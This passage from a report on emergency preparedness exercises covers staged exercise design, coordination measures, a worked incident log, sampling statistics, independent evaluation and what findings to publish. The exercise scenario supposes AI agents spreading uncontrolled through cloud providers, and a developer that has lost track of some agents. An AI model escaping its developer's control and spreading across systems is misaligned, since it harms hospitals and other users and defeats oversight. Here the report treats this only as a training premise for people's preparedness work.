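|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact test | Answer a call or email | None | Someone who can act replies every time within the agreed limit |
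| 2. Scripted practice | Walk through the plan, then carry out one procedure | Full | Players know their own powers and can complete the procedure |
| 3. Short branching exercise | Handle a two-hour incident with two or three organisations | Date known, subject hidden | Players reach a decision without help from the organisers |
| 4. Six-hour exercise | Play the full scenario, with the opposing team limited to a list of moves | Two-week window | Players find the cause and stop the agents without a reset |
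| 5. Free play | Face an opposing team that can choose its own moves and attack the channels | Two-week window | Repeat with a new hidden cause |

The electricity industry already has something like the lower part of this sequence. Graham's *GridEx VIII* describes a ready-made slide deck for a tabletop, a "GridEx-in-a-Box" with two short scenarios for utilities with few staff, and the full exercise. The organisers of an AI exercise could offer similar packages to hospitals and small cloud companies, which will never have their own planning teams. AI models may make early practice even cheaper. *AgentBnB* (2025) describes a browser-based cyber tabletop supported by language models. A pilot with a small group of graduate students showed that the system could work, but the results may not carry over to security staff on a night shift.

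The order of the stages is mostly a matter of judgment. Chambers and colleagues found several studies that recommended teaching before or during an exercise, which supports putting scripted practice early, but they found nothing on when to introduce surprise. The contact test comes first because it needs few resources and no training. A team that fails at stage 4 should go back only as far as the problem requires. For example, if the deputy did not know her powers, she needs an hour of scripted practice, but the other 39 players do not need to repeat it.

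## Measuring coordination and reporting the results

Free play can expose a serious failure that the after-action report then describes only as "communication needs improvement". The people who have to fix it need to know when it happened, which organisations it occurred between and how much delay it caused. Evaluators can record all of this if they decide beforehand what to measure.

*Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* (Beerens and Tehler, 2016) found that researchers often use exercises in their studies but seldom study how the exercises are evaluated. *Improving disaster response evaluations* (Beerens, 2021) reports that most of the 43 papers he and Tehler had reviewed gave no evidence that their evaluation methods worked. Beerens also read evaluation reports by Dutch emergency authorities, which rarely explained how the evaluators had collected their data or reached their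 conclusions. In *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2014), Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger drew on more than 70 exercises they had designed and evaluated. They say that evaluation is often improvised, that much of the data is narrative, and that agencies very rarely use the same measures.

Without fixed measures, it is hard to tell whether teams are improving. Verheul, Dückers and colleagues compared the first and last exercise reports that Dutch hospitals submitted. The number of items for improvement rose in six categories, fell in six and stayed the same in two, and the researchers could not establish that the teams had learned anything. A longer list does not necessarily mean that a hospital got worse, since the exercise may have been harder or the evaluator more observant.

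### Four measures

Each form of coordination failure needs its own measure, and situational awareness needs two:

| Form of failure | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Decision time | Time from the first signal that reaches any player to a decision by someone entitled to make it |
| Communication | Message success | Of all messages that ask for something, the share that the right person received, understood and acted on |
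| Situational awareness | Agreement | Share of pairs of organisations that give the same answer to the same factual question at the same moment |
| Situational awareness | Report lag | Time from an event to its appearance in the picture that decision-makers use |

Decision time starts when a signal arrives, even if nobody notices it, because the exercise also tests whether people notice. Organisers should list beforehand who has the authority to make each decision, so that evaluators don't count decisions made by anyone else. An observer can check whether a recipient has understood a message by asking her what the sender wants. A refusal with reasons counts as acting on a message. A repeated request counts only once, so that duplicates like those in Crimson Contagion don't distort the total.

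Agreement is useful only for facts that several organisations need. *Information sharing in interteam responses to disaster* (Waring, Alison and colleagues, 2018) points out that sharing everything with everyone would overwhelm people. A hospital needs to know whether its cloud provider is about to suspend its accounts, but not which program contains a software flaw.

### A worked log

Suppose that observers record the following in one run of the six-hour exercise on AI agents in the cloud. The agents are spreading through providers A and B, and the numbered messages each ask for something:

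| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.00 | Provider A gets an alert about odd sign-ins. The neighbouring country's cyber agency emails the national agency, asking it to look into strange traffic (message 1) |
| 10.05 | The national agency's duty officer opens message 1 |
| 10.15 | A customer complains to provider B |
| 10.30 | The hospitals' booking system stops |
| 10.40 | The hospital group asks the national agency whether anyone else is affected (message 2). The duty officer notes it as a request for repairs |
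| 10.50 | She asks provider A to check for odd sign-ins (message 3), and it finds them |
| 11.00 | She emails the same question to provider B (message 4), at an address nobody reads |
| 11.10 | She asks the developer whether it has lost track of any agents (message 5). Its lawyer holds back the reply |
| 11.20 | She asks the minister's deputy to approve a request for a suspension (message 6) |
| 11.25 | The booking failure appears in the national agency's situation report |
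| 11.50 | The deputy signs the request and sends it to provider A (message 7) |
| 12.10 | Provider A suspends the accounts |

The decision time is 170 minutes, from 9.00 to 11.50. The email sat in the inbox for 65 minutes, and the duty officer took another 45 minutes to call provider A. She approached the deputy 30 minutes after that, and the deputy took 30 minutes to sign. An evaluator who started the clock at 11.20 would report a decision time of only 30 minutes and miss the longest delay. The suspension took effect 20 minutes after the decision. Evaluators should report this delay separately because it has different causes.

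The right person received six of the seven messages, understood five and acted on four. The three failures need different fixes. Message 4 needs a better address, message 2 needs a clearer form, and message 5 needs an agreement with the developer about what its lawyer will release in an emergency.

The report lag for the booking failure is 55 minutes. The complaint to provider B had not reached the situation report by 12.10, so its lag is at least 115 minutes. Evaluators should include unreported events like this one in their results, because an average of only the reported events would leave out the worst cases.

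At 11.30 the observers also put three questions to four of the players, separately and at the same moment. Four players make six pairs:

| Question and true answer | Hospital group | Provider A | National agency | Minister's deputy | Pairs agreeing | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which providers are affected? (A and B) | A | A | A | A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Has the booking system stopped? (Yes) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Don't know | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
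| Who can request a suspension? (Minister or deputy) | National agency | Minister or deputy | Minister or deputy | Minister only | 1 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

Overall, 10 of 18 pairs agreed and 5 of 12 answers were correct. The players agreed most on the question they all got wrong, so evaluators need to report accuracy alongside agreement. The third row may also explain why the deputy took half an hour to sign.

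Researchers have used similar questions in real exercises. *Psychophysiology, task complexity, and team factors determine emergency response teams’ shared beliefs* (Sætrevik, 2015) studied the six emergency response teams of an energy company. During a status meeting, team members wrote down answers to questions such as where the incident was, what state the staff were in and what the team's priorities were. Sætrevik scored each answer from 0 to 1 for its closeness to the leader's answer. The leader's answer is a reasonable substitute for the truth when nobody fully knows it, but this scoring would reward a team for sharing its leader's mistake. The organisers of an AI exercise can instead compare answers with the sealed account of the true cause.

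*Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets* describes a military team whose answers the researchers scored as right or wrong. They used the members' average score to measure the team's shared awareness. An average can hide disagreement, because two people who each know a different half of the facts get the same average as two people who know the same half.

Questions can also influence play. Asking which providers are affected may prompt someone to call provider B. Observers should therefore ask only a few questions and include some irrelevant ones. Players who answer well may still respond poorly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situational awareness and performance.

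A log like this can lead readers to blame individuals unfairly. Savoia and colleagues note that evaluators usually observe individuals but draw conclusions about whole organisations or systems. The duty officer appears in half the rows, so a careless reader might blame her for message 4, although the dead address came from her agency's contact list.

### What people say afterwards

Asking players how the exercise went takes much less effort. Questionnaires and rating scales were among the most common methods in the 29 studies that Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) found in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* that ten of 13 studies measured participants' reactions, while only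 two looked for changes in later behaviour.

A recent example is *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments*, which reports an average improvement of 34.8 percentage points after a full-scale exercise. The figure comes from 17 participants' ratings of their own competence. They may well have learned something, but people can also leave an exercise more confident without performing any better. In Sætrevik's two experiments, members' ratings of their own awareness were not associated with how closely their beliefs matched their leader's.

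Crimson Contagion shows how much the number of participants reporting a problem can depend on when they are asked. During play, three of the twelve states indicated they were unclear about how the government would distribute stored vaccine and supplies from the national stockpile. According to HHS, nearly all of the states confirmed at the After-Action Meeting that this had been a challenge.

States may have been confused during play without showing it. A state that had not yet tried to order vaccine had no reason to discover that it didn't know how, and a busy official may not stop to report that she is confused. States may also have exaggerated the problem at the meeting, since it is easy to agree with a complaint once others have made it. The published record does not show how much each explanation contributed. If observers had asked each of the twelve states on the second day who decided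 how much stored vaccine it would receive, they would have had a much better count of the confused states.

Opinions can also come from an unrepresentative sample. HHS reports that state press officers found a series of national calls useful, but the officers whose contact details were missing could not rate them. Evaluators should therefore report how many people were supposed to be on a call as well as what those present thought of it.

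Debriefs are still the best way to find out why something happened. The log shows that the deputy took 30 minutes, but only she can say whether she spent them checking her powers. Chambers and colleagues describe adding a second debrief a few weeks after the first. Having players write down their answers alone before the group discussion would also help, so that the first confident speaker doesn't influence what the others remember.

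### Why one run proves little

If the deputy hesitates once, the organisers know that this can happen. They learn much less if she doesn't, because many failures occur only some of the time.

Suppose that a failure has a chance p of appearing in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it stays hidden in one run is 1 − p, so the chance that it stays hidden in all of n runs is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n:

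| Chance of failure per run (p) | Chance of seeing it in one run | Chance of seeing it in four runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 5 |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 14 |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 59 |

A failure that would spoil one emergency in five has a 41 per cent chance of not appearing in any of four full exercises. Even a failure that occurs slightly more than half the time would be missed by all four about once in 20 attempts. A government that holds one national exercise a year could therefore run four successful exercises in four years and still have a serious weakness.

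These figures assume that runs are independent, but real runs often share players or a script. If the script has the control cell approve the suspension, the deputy's hesitation can never appear, whether the exercise is run once or a hundred times.

Using the same players in several runs can make failures harder to detect. Suppose that one deputy in five doesn't know her powers, and that such a deputy always hesitates. Four runs with four randomly chosen deputies have a 59 per cent chance of revealing this, but four runs with the same deputy have only a 20 per cent chance. Players also learn. If practice halves the chance of a failure after each run, starting from 20 per cent, four runs have only a 33 per cent chance of revealing it, and further runs can't raise that above 35 per cent. Any improvement in those players doesn't extend to staff who didn't take part, such as the night shift.

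Fourteen runs of the six-hour exercise would take more than 4,600 hours of staff time, which few governments would pay for. Organisers can instead repeat the short steps that matter most. For example, 14 runs of a one-hour test of whether a deputy will sign a request, with five people in each run, would take 70 hours of staff time. Each run should use a different deputy and different details. Short tests will miss failures that build up over an afternoon, so organisers still need the full exercise, but they don't have to rely on it to find every failure.

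### Who judges, and against what

The organisers of an exercise have an interest in its success, so somebody else should evaluate it. The 61 practitioners convened by Savoia and colleagues wanted enough trained external evaluators to identify the root causes of failures. Evaluators need training as much as independence. Beerens found that Dutch evaluators relied heavily on observation, which is weak if the observers are inexperienced or the report doesn't explain how they reached their conclusions.

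Outside evaluators may miss things an insider would notice, such as a duty officer avoiding a colleague who never answers. A mixed team could catch these, with the outsiders controlling the final text. Two evaluators should also score the same messages separately. If one counts five messages as understood and the other counts three, the definition of "understood" needs work before anyone compares the result with last year's. Countries could lend one another evaluators. INEGMA-E2's *A Framework for Evaluation Concepts* (2022) came from a European project to create an international network of evaluators and a common method.

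Before the exercise, the organisers and each participating organisation should write down which failures they expect and how likely each one is. The national agency, for example, might put the chance of a warning sitting unread in an inbox at 5 per cent. Written predictions make it harder to claim afterwards that everyone already knew about the inbox. They also show which organisations misjudge themselves, as many health departments did in RAND's telephone tests. The observers should not see the predictions until they have finished scoring, because the predictions may bias their scores.

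Players may also start trying to score well on the measures instead of coordinating well. If ministers reward short decision times, a deputy can sign before asking whether a suspension would harm patients. Automatic replies raise the share of messages that seem to have arrived, and organisations can reach perfect agreement by all copying the same situation report. Evaluators can make scores harder to inflate by pairing measures so that rushing to improve one is likely to worsen the other, such as decision time and the number of decisions that players later reverse. They should also keep the factual questions secret and change them each time.

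The temptation is greater when results affect budgets or careers. Savoia and colleagues distinguish measuring for accountability, which requires the same measures everywhere, from measuring for improvement, which requires local detail. Organizers often try to do both in one exercise. Beerens found that Dutch authorities described some test exercises as learning exercises when their main purpose was to check whether regions met legal requirements. Players should know beforehand which kind of exercise they are in. It would be sensible to use frequent small exercises for improvement and an occasional independent one for accountability.

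### What to publish

Many agencies are reluctant to share their exercise data because they fear public criticism, according to Savoia and colleagues. This leaves researchers with too little data to find out which methods work. The risk of helping an attacker is a better reason for secrecy, but it applies to only part of a typical report:

| Kind of finding | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| The design of the exercise and the definition of each measure | With the report |
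| Times and totals by role, such as 65 minutes for a duty desk to open a warning | With the report |
| The exact weakness, such as which inbox nobody watches at night | After a retest shows that the repair works, or on a fixed date |
| Private telephone numbers, passwords and working methods of attack | Never |

Publishing the second row carries some risk, because an attacker learns that warnings can go unread for an hour. But other countries' agencies also learn to check their own inboxes, and they probably gain more than the attacker does. HHS restricted the whole Crimson Contagion report, although a footnote about how many states were confused over vaccine distribution would have done little to help anyone planning harm.

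The third row is hard to apply if nobody has repaired the weakness by the fixed date. Publishing the details would endanger the people who depend on the system, while further silence would remove the pressure on whoever should have fixed it. The government could instead announce that a serious weakness remains, name the official responsible, and give the details in private to a parliamentary committee that can demand a new deadline.

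The wording of the findings also affects how useful they are. In an experiment, Beerens varied evaluation texts and asked Dutch crisis professionals to rate them. They rated texts with clear conclusions as more useful for both learning and holding people to account, and texts with a clear analysis as more useful for learning. For the worked log, one finding might read: "The national agency opened the first foreign warning after 65 minutes, because it arrived in a shared inbox that nobody was assigned to watch. This was the longest single delay before the suspension." From this, the agency's head would know what to fix and the next evaluator would know which time to measure again.
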